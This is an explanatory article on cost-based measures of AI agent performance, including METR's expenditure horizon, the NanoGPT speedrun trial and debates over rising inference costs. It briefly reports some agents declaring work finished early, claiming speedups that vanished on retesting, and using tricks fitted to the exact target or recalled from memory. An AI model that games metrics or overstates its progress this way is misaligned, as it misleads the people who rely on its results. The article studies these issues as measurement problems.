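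Most evaluations report s_A(b), the score at a fixed budget b. The agent in the example scores 2 on a budget of $100 and 4 on a budget of $400. If the curve is still rising, the choice of budget can decide which model looks best. *Infrathon* (2026) tests agents on making AI infrastructure run faster. On three of its tasks, the model leading halfway through the budget didn't finish first, and on two tasks the lead changed after three-quarters of the budget.

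Agents may also spend much less than their budget. In *RSIGym* (2026), where agents try to improve a smaller model, each agent could spend $500 on each of five runs. The agent Sol 6 spent $162 of its $2,500 total, and Opus 5.5 spent $2,084. Agents often stop early even when more work could help. Both research agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) finished with more than half their budget for model calls unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Evaluators can prompt agents to continue, but they should report doing so because the prompt changes the curve.

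Another option is to raise the budget until more money hardly improves the score, and report the score at that plateau. The agent in the example never plateaus, so its reported score depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses for stopping. If the evaluator stops when another dollar adds less than 0.01 points, the agent gets $100 and scores 2. With a threshold of 0.001 points, it gets $10,000 and scores 20.

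Agents' scores level off at different times, and some are still rising when the test ends. On 188 problems from the Frontier-CS benchmark, two of the three agents in *AREX-2* (2026) stopped improving within two to three hours. The third, also called AREX-2, rose from 65.9 after two hours to 70.7 after five, when the test ended, so its plateau is unknown. The harness can also cause a plateau. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that gains on AI research tasks typically stopped after about nine hours, and linked this to agents losing track of their work as the context filled up.

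Spending at fixed score, x_A(s), is the least the agent must spend to reach score s. In the example, x_A(s) = 25 × s², so a score of 4 costs $400 and a score of 8 costs $1,600. Researchers often use this measure to track how quickly AI gets cheaper. It is undefined for an agent that never reaches the target score. This is a serious gap, because METR sees some evidence that new models improve mostly by reaching scores that older ones couldn't reach at almost any price.

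If scores keep rising as spending increases, an evaluator can report how fast they rise. One measure is AISI's points gained per doubling of the token budget. Another is elasticity, the percentage by which the score rises for each 1% of extra spending. In the example, elasticity is 0.5 at every point on the curve. Neither measure works if the curve follows no regular pattern, and neither shows how high the scores are. Two agents can have the same elasticity even if one always scores ten times as high as the other.

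The last measure in this group subtracts the cost from the value of the result. If each point is worth v dollars to the user, the net value is:

net value = the largest value, over all x, of v × s_A(x) − x

If the user values each point at $100, the best plan is to spend $100 for two points, which leaves a net value of $100. At $500 a point, the best plan is to spend $2,500 for ten points, which leaves a net value of $2,500. METR also expresses each result as the score that the user would like equally well if it were free, which is 1 point in the first case and 5 in the second.

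Someone therefore has to decide how much a point of score is worth, and users will disagree. The value of a point may also depend on where it falls on the scale. When the score is a chance of success, going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because a user can stop checking a system that never fails.

### Measures that use a human as the yardstick

People's spending offers a scale that users can relate to their own work. Let x_H(s) be the smallest amount with which a human reaches score s, which is $200 × s in the example. The human-equivalent spending of an agent with budget b is:

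human-equivalent spending = x_H(s_A(b))

With $400, the agent does work that would cost $800 from a human. METR's time horizon uses a similar comparison, but it reduces each result to a pass or a fail against one human threshold. Human-equivalent spending keeps the whole score, so an evaluator learns more from each run. However, the evaluator has to measure the whole human curve, and can't calculate a value for an agent that scores higher than any human in the data. The result also still depends on b. In the example, the agent's work is worth four times its cost at $100 and half its cost at $6,400.

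The expenditure horizon removes the choice of budget by looking for the point where the two curves cross:

expenditure horizon = the largest x at which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

In the example, this is $1,600. With less money the agent does better than a human, and with more money the human does better.

The crossing is hard to locate when the curves run nearly parallel. For example, another agent that scores 0.01 × x^0.9, which is almost a straight line like the human's, has an expenditure horizon of $1,024. If its scores were 10% higher at every budget, its horizon would rise to about $2,660. The same improvement would move the original agent's horizon only from $1,600 to about $1,940.

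An agent can stop being the best use of the next dollar long before humans overtake it. The largest saving relative to a human takes this into account:

saving = the largest value, over all x, of x_H(s_A(x)) − x

The example's agent saves the most, $400, when it spends $400 on work that would cost $800 from a human. At that point, an extra dollar buys the same improvement from the agent as from a human. Between $400 and $1,600, the agent has still achieved more than a human would have for the same money, but each further dollar would achieve more if spent on human work. The saving equals the net value when each point is worth $200, the price of getting it from a human. METR considers the saving closer to an agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon is, but harder to explain and estimate.

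Finally, human-relative cost compares what the two spend to reach the same score:

human-relative cost = x_H(s) / x_A(s)

This figure divides the human's cost by the agent's, so a higher value favours the agent. (The cost ratio is its inverse.) In the example it equals 8/s, where s is the score, which gives 4 at a score of 2, 2 at a score of 4 and 1 at a score of 8. An evaluator who quotes only "four times cheaper than a human" has chosen the easy target of 2. The figure is the same at every score only if one curve is the other with all its costs multiplied by a constant.

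### Two agents in opposite orders

Suppose a second, quicker agent gains 0.04 points per dollar until it has spent $150 and scored 6, then stops improving. The table compares it with the original, steadier agent.

| Measure | Steady agent | Quick agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score at $100 | 2 | 4 |
| Score at $1,600 | 8 | 6 |
| Spending to reach a score of 4 | $400 | $100 |
| Spending to reach a score of 8 | $1,600 | No value |
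| Human-equivalent spending at $400 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Expenditure horizon | $1,600 | $1,200 |
| Largest saving | $400 | $1,050 |
| Human-relative cost at a score of 4 | 2 | 8 |

The steady agent has the longer expenditure horizon, but the quick agent saves more than twice as much money. A company whose own engineers can take over the work should run the quick agent for $150 and then pay the engineers, while a company with $1,600 and no engineers should choose the steady agent. No single measure serves both companies, so it is useful to publish the curve and say which decision the headline figure is for.

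The quick agent's horizon ($1,200) and saving ($1,050) are close. This happens whenever a curve rises steeply and then flattens, as the curves for METR's agents did on some real tasks.

### Why humans overtake agents

The expenditure horizon is finite only if humans eventually do better than agents with the same budget as budgets grow. METR cites two benchmarks where this happened. One of them, RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research and engineering tasks, measured human and agent scores against both time and money. Agents scored higher at small budgets, and humans scored higher at large ones. The money comparison left out the cost of running experiments, which can be a large part of the cost of AI research.

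*PaperBench* (2025) found a similar crossing on the task of replicating AI research papers. Its human baseline came from eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. OpenAI's o1 led at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the humans were ahead after 24 hours. The crossing would fall at a different point if measured in dollars instead of hours, because an hour of o1 and an hour of a machine-learning specialist don't cost the same. Both benchmarks tested models that are now old.

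Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain the pattern by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks apples more cheaply than a person but can reach only the low branches. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on the human and the agent, then:

share of apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples that the agent can reach, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which the human and the agent find apples as they spend. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high apples, which only the human can pick.

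Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples. With spending in thousands of dollars, let r_A be 1 and r_H be 0.1, so the agent finds low apples at ten times the rate per dollar.

| Spending | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by the human alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $5,100 | 40% | 40% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon is about $5,100, but a sensible buyer would stop using the agent much earlier. Cunningham and Shetty derive the spending at which the next dollar achieves the same from either:

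switching point = (1 / r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)]

With these numbers, the expression in square brackets is 6 and the switching point is about $1,790. By then the agent has picked a third of all the apples. Paying a human to pick them would have cost about $4,050, so the largest saving is about $2,260.

In this model, even if an agent beats a human with $1,790, running it twice does not double the gain. The first run picks 33% of the apples, but a second run at the same price picks fewer than 6% more, because the remaining low apples are scarce and the high ones are still out of reach.

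For the same reason, the horizon depends on who has already worked on the problem. Earlier work by agents shortens it because they pick only low apples, while humans pick low and high apples in equal proportion and so don't change where the curves cross. If one agent has already spent $1,790 on the tree, an identical second agent has an expenditure horizon of zero. A short horizon on a well-known problem may therefore reflect earlier work by other agents rather than a lack of capability.

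An experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fits this picture. Over two days, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the time to train a GPT-2-level model by about 11%. Most were adjustments to existing settings. But Cunningham and Shetty's model assumes a fixed limit to the agent's reach and ignores the possibility that a human discovery opens up new work for agents. Its numbers are also imprecise. Their post puts the work that agents could contribute to a frontier problem in March 2026 at about a week of a professional's time in one place and about a month in another.

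### METR's trial on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried out the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the clock stops when the model's prediction error on a fixed set of text falls to a target. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

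The contest suits the measure because progress has come in many small steps and anyone can check a claim within minutes. It also resembles real research in some ways. Muon, a training method invented in the contest, is now used to train much larger models. But the NanoGPT model has only 124 million parameters, and METR (2026) warned in an earlier note that improvements at this scale may not carry over to the largest models.

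METR first estimated what humans spend on each 1% speedup. In interviews, two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total, for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort from the code and discussion behind the records. Its estimates averaged 10 hours for each 1%, but its total for the six records from the interviews was 37% below what the contributors reported. METR scaled the model's estimates up to match, which gave about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

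METR adjusted one method to fit the other, so the two don't really confirm each other. The price is based on what two people remember about six records. METR's 95% range for the adjustment alone would put the price between about $1,600 and $3,900.

The estimate also leaves out some human work. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over the year, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. That is more than the average of 24 hours that METR counted for each of the six records. The estimate also excludes the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records, and of people who tried to set a record but never did. These omissions make human progress look cheaper than it was. METR left out the contributors' computing costs too, but these matter less because they were at most about $500 a record.

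METR then ran six models once each, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. A run could last five days and cost up to about $10,000, including model calls and processors. Each agent had 32 H100s for experiments, and the harness prompted it to continue if it declared itself finished too soon. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tests hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will keep some that were fast only by chance. METR therefore retested every version that an agent reported as progress, along with the best three for every $500 spent, running each at least 40 times. All the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which left both with an expenditure horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a final speedup of about 1.5%, followed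 by GPT-5.5 at $2,300, with a speedup of about 1%.

At METR's assumed wage, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. METR estimates that people have spent about 1,650 hours on the whole contest, worth about $250,000. It concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on the contest.

The gap between the best two models may not mean much, because METR ran each only once. METR's error bands cover noise in the training times but not the chance that a model would have tried different ideas in a second run.

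Some of the speedup came from ideas that the contest's maintainer would not accept. He judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He praised GPT-5.5's redesign of the data loader, which the model found by comparing step times in its training logs, and rejected tricks that worked only because they were fitted closely to the exact target. If only acceptable gains count, the horizons are at most about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5. METR's *Notes* report a similar share in ordinary software work, where maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written repairs that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

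Another problem was that a model could remember improvements instead of finding them. In earlier runs that started from a much older record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements, and it used some that humans had found after that record. METR therefore didn't count those runs as evidence. Starting from record 78 avoids most of the problem, and no model showed knowledge of later records when asked. But the program at record 78 already contained some improvements from other agents, which shortens the horizon under the apple-picking model.

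### How far the answer depends on the price of human work

METR repeated the calculation for its two best models, using a lower and a higher price for human progress. Dividing each horizon by its price gives the speedup at which the human and the agent are equal.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 horizon | Opus 4.8 speedup | GPT-5.5 horizon | GPT-5.5 speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
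| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

When the price of human work rises tenfold, Opus 4.8's horizon grows 120-fold. Nearly all of the disproportionate growth occurs between $1,000 and $2,500. At the lowest price, humans overtake the agent near the start of its run, before it has found most of its improvements, whereas at $2,500 they overtake it after it has found most of them. The agent improves little after that, so above $2,500 the horizon grows almost in proportion to the price.

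METR argues that the method still works if its human estimate is wrong, because the speedup at the crossing should change less than the horizon and the models should keep their relative positions. The speedup does change less than the horizon throughout the table, but it is stable only between $2,500 and $10,000. Between $1,000 and $2,500, Opus 4.8's speedup rises 11-fold and its horizon rises more than 27-fold. The models keep their relative positions only roughly, since GPT-5.5 comes out ahead at the lowest price. Given the missing human hours, the true price is probably above $2,500, where the method is also most stable.

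The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 that a run could spend, so it is correct only if Opus 4.8 would not have improved further after the run ended. Any later improvement would lengthen the horizon.

METR also expects that a more efficient harness would make little difference to the horizons, even though experiments took most of the money. The effect depends on the shape of the curve. If both agents in the invented example cost half as much to run, the quick agent's horizon would stay at $1,200, while the steady agent's would double to $3,200. METR describes its agents' curves as typically L-shaped, like the quick agent's, but it also reports that the newer models kept improving as spending reached thousands of dollars, so a cheaper harness could matter more than METR expects.

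### Later models on a related speedrun

METR's trial did not include the later models Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* pointed out. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, tested all three on another version of the speedrun, in which contestants reduce the number of training steps instead of the training time. The study covered 153 runs with 18 models. Each run had eight Nvidia H200 processors and no internet access, and some lasted more than eight days.

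Agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human claim was 2,600 steps, or 690 fewer. The table shows the share of that 690-step gap that each model's best run had closed after 24 hours and by its last record. The 24-hour shares were calculated from the published step counts.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at best | Agent time to best result |
|---|---|---|---|
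| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 is large in the final results but was only 35 steps after 24 hours. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps at that point, so the early lead could easily be chance. After the first day, Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each model, so the final figures are better than a typical run would produce.

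The newer models clearly did better than Opus 4.8, and METR's horizons probably understate what agents could do by the time METR published them. We don't know how much longer the newer models' horizons would be, because Prime Intellect didn't estimate what the human improvements had cost. Prime Intellect's agents also started well behind the best human work, where easier gains remain, while METR's started close to it. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

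### When agents win at every budget

If agents outscore humans at every spending level above some point, the expenditure horizon has no finite value. Suppose an agent on the invented task scores 0.01 × x, twice the human's score for the same money. The curves never cross, and the saving has no maximum, because every extra dollar spent on the agent increases the saving by a dollar. A better agent that scored 0.02 × x would get the same two results, so neither measure would show that it was better.

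Human-relative cost still gives one number for each agent, 2 for the first and 4 for the second, at every score. METR suggests that evaluators could then also describe agents the way economists describe human research, by the dollars needed for each 1% of improvement or by the elasticity. Losing the horizon would be important, because many definitions would count frontier AI research as automated if agents beat humans at every budget across the whole field.

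Even before then, horizons are hard to average across tasks. If an agent wins at every budget on one task and loses at every budget on another, its horizons are infinite and zero. Their mean is infinite, however badly the agent does on the second task.

### Humans and agents together

The expenditure horizon compares humans and agents as alternatives, though a research team can use both. In the apple-picking example, with $10,000, the agent alone picks 40% of the apples and the human alone picks 63%. A team that spends $1,790 on the agent and the rest on the human picks 71%. The team's curve never falls below the human's, so the team has no finite expenditure horizon. The saving is still meaningful, because a human working alone would need roughly $12,260 to do as well, about $2,260 more than the team spends.

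In that example the agent finishes before the human starts. In real collaboration, people direct agents, check their results and sometimes waste time on bad ones. METR expects a team of humans and agents to beat either working alone if people choose well when to use AI, but it cites a 2025 experiment in which people did worse with AI than without it. More recent surveys estimate productivity gains of around two times in METR's research and around four times in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Both estimates rely on people's judgements of their own work, and METR and Anthropic both advise caution.

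A method by Erol and colleagues (2025), which METR describes, assigns each problem to whichever model or human expert has the lowest cost per success, and counts that as the problem's cost. Suppose an expert charges $134 for each of three problems, and a model's cost per success is $10 on the first and $40 on the second, but it never solves the third. Sending the first two to the model and the third to the expert costs an average of about $61 per problem. But an evaluator can make these assignments only after testing the model on the problems. A user has to guess beforehand which ones the model can solve, and pays for wrong guesses.

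Measuring a real team's curve would require an experiment that compares researchers working with and without AI, ideally at several budgets. METR thinks such an experiment would be very informative but hard to organise, and its chart of a team's curve is hypothetical.

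## Are longer time horizons bought with higher spending?

AISI found that a larger token budget can lengthen the same model's horizon. Some of the growth in METR's horizons could therefore come from spending more on each task rather than from better models. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that higher spending explains part of the growth, and that the best agents might be getting more expensive relative to people.

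### Ord's hourly cost

Ord's measure is:

hourly cost = cost of an attempt at a task as long as the model's 50% horizon / length of that horizon in human hours

If a model with a two-hour horizon costs $30 to run on a task that takes a human two hours, its hourly cost is $15, even if it finishes in ten minutes. This figure can be compared directly with a wage. The hourly cost stays the same if horizons and costs both triple every year, and rises if costs grow faster than horizons.

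Ord used a chart of time horizon against cost per task, which METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. METR's total spending on each model can't show what a given time horizon costs, because METR sometimes spends many times more than it takes for the success rate to level off. On the chart, the curve for humans is nearly straight, at about $120 an hour at best, while the agents' curves rise and then flatten.

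Ord marked two points on each agent's curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest. Doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon before that point and less than doubles it afterwards. The "saturation point" is where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

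The table gives his figures for three models from 2025. The last column divides each hourly cost by $120.

| Model | Point on the curve | Hourly cost | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
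| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 290% |

For a two-hour task, GPT-5 costs as much as an engineer paid $120 an hour but fails about half the time, so the engineer is the better choice.

On the chart, Ord saw a weak but clear tendency for models with longer horizons to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He expects practical uses of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

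He also lists several weaknesses. The chart covers few models, and he didn't calculate a trend line or a correlation. The prices for OpenAI's reasoning models seem to have been estimates based on an older model, o1, and the true costs could be several times lower. If the chart used something close to o3's original price, OpenAI's 80% price cut alone would reduce the $350 to about $70.

Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date either, which is a serious gap in an argument about change over time. Near the top of the curve, the hourly cost was $350 for o3, which METR added to its results in April 2025, $13 for Grok 4, added in July, and $120 for GPT-5, added in August. This is not a rising trend. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model with a shorter horizon, both had a sweet-spot cost of 40 cents an hour.

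### Paying more for the same work, or paying for more work

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputes Ord's interpretation. It points out that the cost of running a model can grow for two reasons. The model may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second raises the cost ratio, which is the model's cost for a task divided by a human's, and brings AI closer to costing too much to be worth using.

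Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour and an old model can do one-hour tasks. The table compares the old model with two possible successors, both able to do four-hour tasks. The figures are invented.

| Model | Task length | Human cost | Model's cost | Hourly cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $120 | $6 | $6 | 5% |
| Successor A | 4 hours | $480 | $24 | $6 | 5% |
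| Successor B | 4 hours | $480 | $240 | $60 | 50% |

Successor A costs four times as much per task as the old model because its tasks are four times as long. Another improvement of the same kind would allow 16-hour tasks for $96, still 5% of the human cost. Successor B has lost most of its price advantage over the engineer, and another tenfold rise in its cost relative to the engineer's would make it five times as expensive.

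Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 resembled successor A. It expects an agent's costs to grow in proportion to task length at first, as a person's do, until the agent nears the limit of its ability and extra spending achieves less and less. It expects better models to keep costs proportional for longer tasks. It allows for exceptions, such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably did spend much more relative to human cost. Redwood says it made up the curves in its post for illustration, so they can't show what happened in 2025.

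The distinction weakens only part of Ord's case. He concludes that the cost of reaching the longest horizons is growing exponentially, which would happen even if every new model were like successor A. He also concludes that hourly costs are rising. This second conclusion already adjusts for task length, because his hourly cost divided by the human wage is the cost ratio at the model's horizon. Ord and Redwood therefore disagree on the factual question of whether that ratio has risen from one model to the next.

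A single model's ratio can rise steeply. On Ord's figures, an attempt with GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, so each doubling of task length in that range multiplies the cost by nearly ten. Redwood describes something similar for work that is easy to check, where doubling the horizon might take eight times the computation. Because the human cost also doubles, a model that started at 5% of human cost would then reach 20%, 80% and 320% after one, two and three doublings.

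Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, thinks few tasks fall in the expensive part of that range, because agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. He also shows that a buyer who keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar of value will have spent a share of the total value equal to the curve's elasticity at that point. With an elasticity of 0.1, that is ten cents for each dollar of value. If he is right, sensible buyers will seldom pay the prices at the top of Ord's curves. But his post is a short draft with little data behind the claim, and o3's estimated $350 an hour would be a counterexample if the estimate is accurate.

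### Where on the curve to read the cost

For each of the three models in Ord's table, the cost depends more on the point chosen than on small errors in the data. Grok 4's hourly cost is over 30 times higher at the start of its plateau than at its sweet spot. We would learn little about either model by comparing one near its limit with another at its cheapest point.

The curve is also hardest to read at the top. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit up to then. The model generally used the tokens, but improved only modestly beyond 5 million. Measuring cost at the limit would therefore count over six times as many tokens as the model needed to reach most of its horizon.

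Some curves also jump just before the limit. Ord took this to mean that those models were still making progress while their curves looked flat. METR attributes the jumps to the harness, which reminds a model to submit its work when its tokens are running out. A model may therefore have had a correct answer ready much earlier, but the chart can't show when.

In an appendix, Ord uses METR's chart for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which counts tokens instead of dollars, and finds the same link between horizon and cost across more models. But METR warns against comparing token totals between models, because the models ran through different interfaces and harnesses. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, made METR's harness use more tokens per action. The chart is therefore better evidence that each model's curve flattens than that one model costs more than another.

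Uncertainty in the horizon makes the hourly cost uncertain too. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If an attempt at a horizon-length task cost $100, the hourly cost could be from $17 to $80. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since much of this error comes from the choice of tasks and affects all the models in a similar way.

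### Successful attempts and all attempts

Kwa and colleagues found that most successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human would, while Ord gives a cost of $120 an hour for GPT-5. These figures measure different things, though they seem hard to reconcile. Kwa and colleagues tested earlier models and looked at the cost of each successful run, on tasks of every length. Ord looked at tasks near the limit of the model's ability, and the costs on his chart are probably spending caps.

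For each budget on its token chart, METR calculates the horizon by counting runs still unfinished at that budget as failures. A run that succeeds after 1 million tokens therefore also counts as a success at 30 million. If METR built the dollar chart the same way, GPT-5 needed a limit of about $240 per attempt to reach a two-hour horizon, but many of its successful attempts at two-hour tasks may have cost much less.

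Leaving out failures has the opposite problem, because users pay for those too. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the size of the gap for newer models. It tested 15 models on 77 long command-line tasks, with a three-hour limit per task, and counted a task as solved if the model earned at least 95% of the available credit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 37.

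| How the cost of GPT-6 Astra is counted | Cost |
|---|---|
| Average for a solved task | $101 |
| Average for an unsolved task | $664 |
| All spending divided by tasks solved | $838 |

For each of the 15 models, between 83% and 99% of the spending went to unsolved tasks. Agents found 58% of their solutions in the first hour, with 18% of the spending. The third hour used 51% of the spending and produced 21% of the solutions, at about $708 each, compared with $90 in the first hour. These figures leave out the discount for cached text, so they overstate the cost of late solutions.

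The benchmark doesn't include human completion times, so nobody can calculate a cost ratio from it. At Ord's $120 an hour, $101 would pay for about 50 minutes of an engineer's time and $838 for seven hours. One task is to rewrite three Python libraries from bare outlines, and another is to answer questions on four legal matters from about 600 documents. Either would surely take a person longer than 50 minutes, but it is much less clear whether the solved tasks would average more than seven hours. If 90% of the tokens had come from a cache at a tenth of the price, the $838 would fall to about $160, enough for 80 minutes of the engineer's time.

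In the same data, nearly all the extra cost of the newer model came from a higher price per token. GPT-6 Astra averaged $397 per task, nearly six times the $68 averaged by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but used only 18% more tokens. Astra solved five more tasks than Sol, and the full set of tasks cost about $25,000 more. That is an expensive improvement for a buyer, but it didn't come from letting the model work much longer.

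### How long does a high price last?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) raises a different objection, that Ord's analysis includes only models that were among the best available at release. His data therefore show what a new capability costs at first, but not later.

Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It falls because companies train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better chips with more efficient software. On FrontierMath, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same accuracy. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, or roughly fivefold at a yearly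 rate.

If a new model can do a task but costs more than a person, this rate gives the time until the two cost the same:

wait in years = ln(cost ratio at release) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

For o3's ratio of 2.9, the wait is about eight months if costs fall fivefold a year and under six months if they fall tenfold. Ord accepts that people would have to wait for expensive capabilities to become cheaper. But his prediction that practical uses will lag by ever larger amounts also requires the ratio at release to keep rising. If that ratio doubled every year, the wait would grow by about four to five months a year.

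Epoch AI agrees with Ord that many harder tasks need longer outputs, which users pay for every time. It also says its own estimate may be too optimistic, because small models trained to imitate larger ones often do better on benchmarks than in real use, and because there is probably a size below which a model can't be a capable general agent. The FrontierMath example concerns mathematical questions, which may not get cheaper at the same rate as long software tasks.

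Prices also vary widely between models available at the same time. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li et al.) found that GLM-5.2 came within 0.033 of Claude Opus 4.7's best score on AI research tasks for a little over a third of the cost. An analysis that includes only the top model for each period will miss cheaper models that score nearly as well.

### Capping spending at a share of human cost

Ord's data support the claim that some of the best models in 2025 became very expensive near the limit of their ability, perhaps more expensive than people. They don't show that the cost ratio rose from one generation to the next. Redwood's suspicion that it mostly didn't rise is plausible and fits Grok 4 well, but one model isn't enough evidence to tell whether it is right.

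As METR (2026) points out, the effect of spending on the time horizon matters most when an agent is still improving at about human cost. By Ord's figures, Grok 4 levelled off at about a tenth of human cost, while GPT-5 and o3 were still improving slowly at costs close to or above a human's.

A reader's comment under Redwood's post suggests comparing how fast inference costs double with how fast horizons double. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. If the cost of a task at the horizon doubles every three months, it grows 16-fold in the same year, so the cost ratio doubles. This comparison works only if the evaluator measures the cost at the same kind of point for every model, such as the sweet spot.

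Capping the spending avoids the need to find such a point. Redwood plots the horizon against cost as a fraction of human cost, and reading every model's curve at one fraction gives its horizon under a cap. The evaluator can calculate it as follows:

1. Work out the human cost of each task from its human time and an hourly wage.
2. Set the model's limit for the task at a fixed share of that cost, such as 5%.
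3. Count an attempt as a success only if the model submitted a passing answer before reaching the limit.
4. Fit METR's usual curve to the successes and failures, and read off the 50% horizon.

At $120 an hour, a cap of 5% of the human cost allows $6 for a one-hour task and $48 for an eight-hour task. A flat $10 limit would be generous for the first task, at about 8% of the human cost, and very strict for the second, at about 1%. In its note on metrics, METR similarly points out that giving every task the same budget measures something different from dividing an average budget according to difficulty.

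Suppose an old model has a horizon of one hour without a cap and 50 minutes with one, and a new model has a horizon of four hours without a cap. If the new model's capped horizon is 3 hours 20 minutes, both horizons have grown fourfold, so none of the growth comes from a higher cost ratio. If the capped horizon is still 50 minutes, all of the growth depends on spending a larger share of human cost. If it is 1 hour 40 minutes, the capped horizon has doubled once and the uncapped horizon twice, so about half the growth, measured in doublings, remains under the cap.

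An evaluator who has logged the cost at each step can do most of this analysis without rerunning anything. But a model that waits for a reminder before giving its answer would fail under a cap applied afterwards, so at least some attempts should be rerun with the limit announced in advance. If the evaluator uses the prices at each model's release, the capped horizon shows what a buyer could get at the time. Repeating the calculation with token counts helps separate the effect of longer runs from that of price changes.

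The newest models are the hardest to compare without a cap. When METR updated its results in May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no published horizon. Under a strict cap, models fail more of the long tasks, which can bring a strong model's horizon below METR's 16-hour limit for reliable estimates. AISI's token cap similarly keeps horizons measurable in its own tests.

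## How are different benchmarks put on one scale?

A cap based on human cost requires knowing how long each task takes a person, and most benchmarks don't have those times. Timing people is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to compare tasks using mainly the models' own results. Most of these methods use item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, where results often have to be compared between students who took different versions of an exam.

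### Estimating ability and difficulty together

In this invented table, three models have each attempted some of four tasks many times.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 27% | not run | not run | 38.5% |
| B | 73% | 50% | 27% | not run | 50% |
| C | not run | not run | 50% | 27% | 38.5% |

Models A and C have the same average, and B seems better than both. But A ran only the easier tasks and C only the harder ones. The simplest form of item response theory, the Rasch model, corrects for this by giving each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b:

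P(success) = logistic(θ − b)

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher, and an 88% chance when it is two units higher. Model B's results are one unit better than model A's on tasks 1 and 2, and model C's are one unit better than B's on task 3. C is therefore two units above A, although A and C have no task in common. If A solves task 1 half the time, C should solve it about 88% of the time. Without B's results, nobody could tell whether C was better than A or had been given easier tasks.

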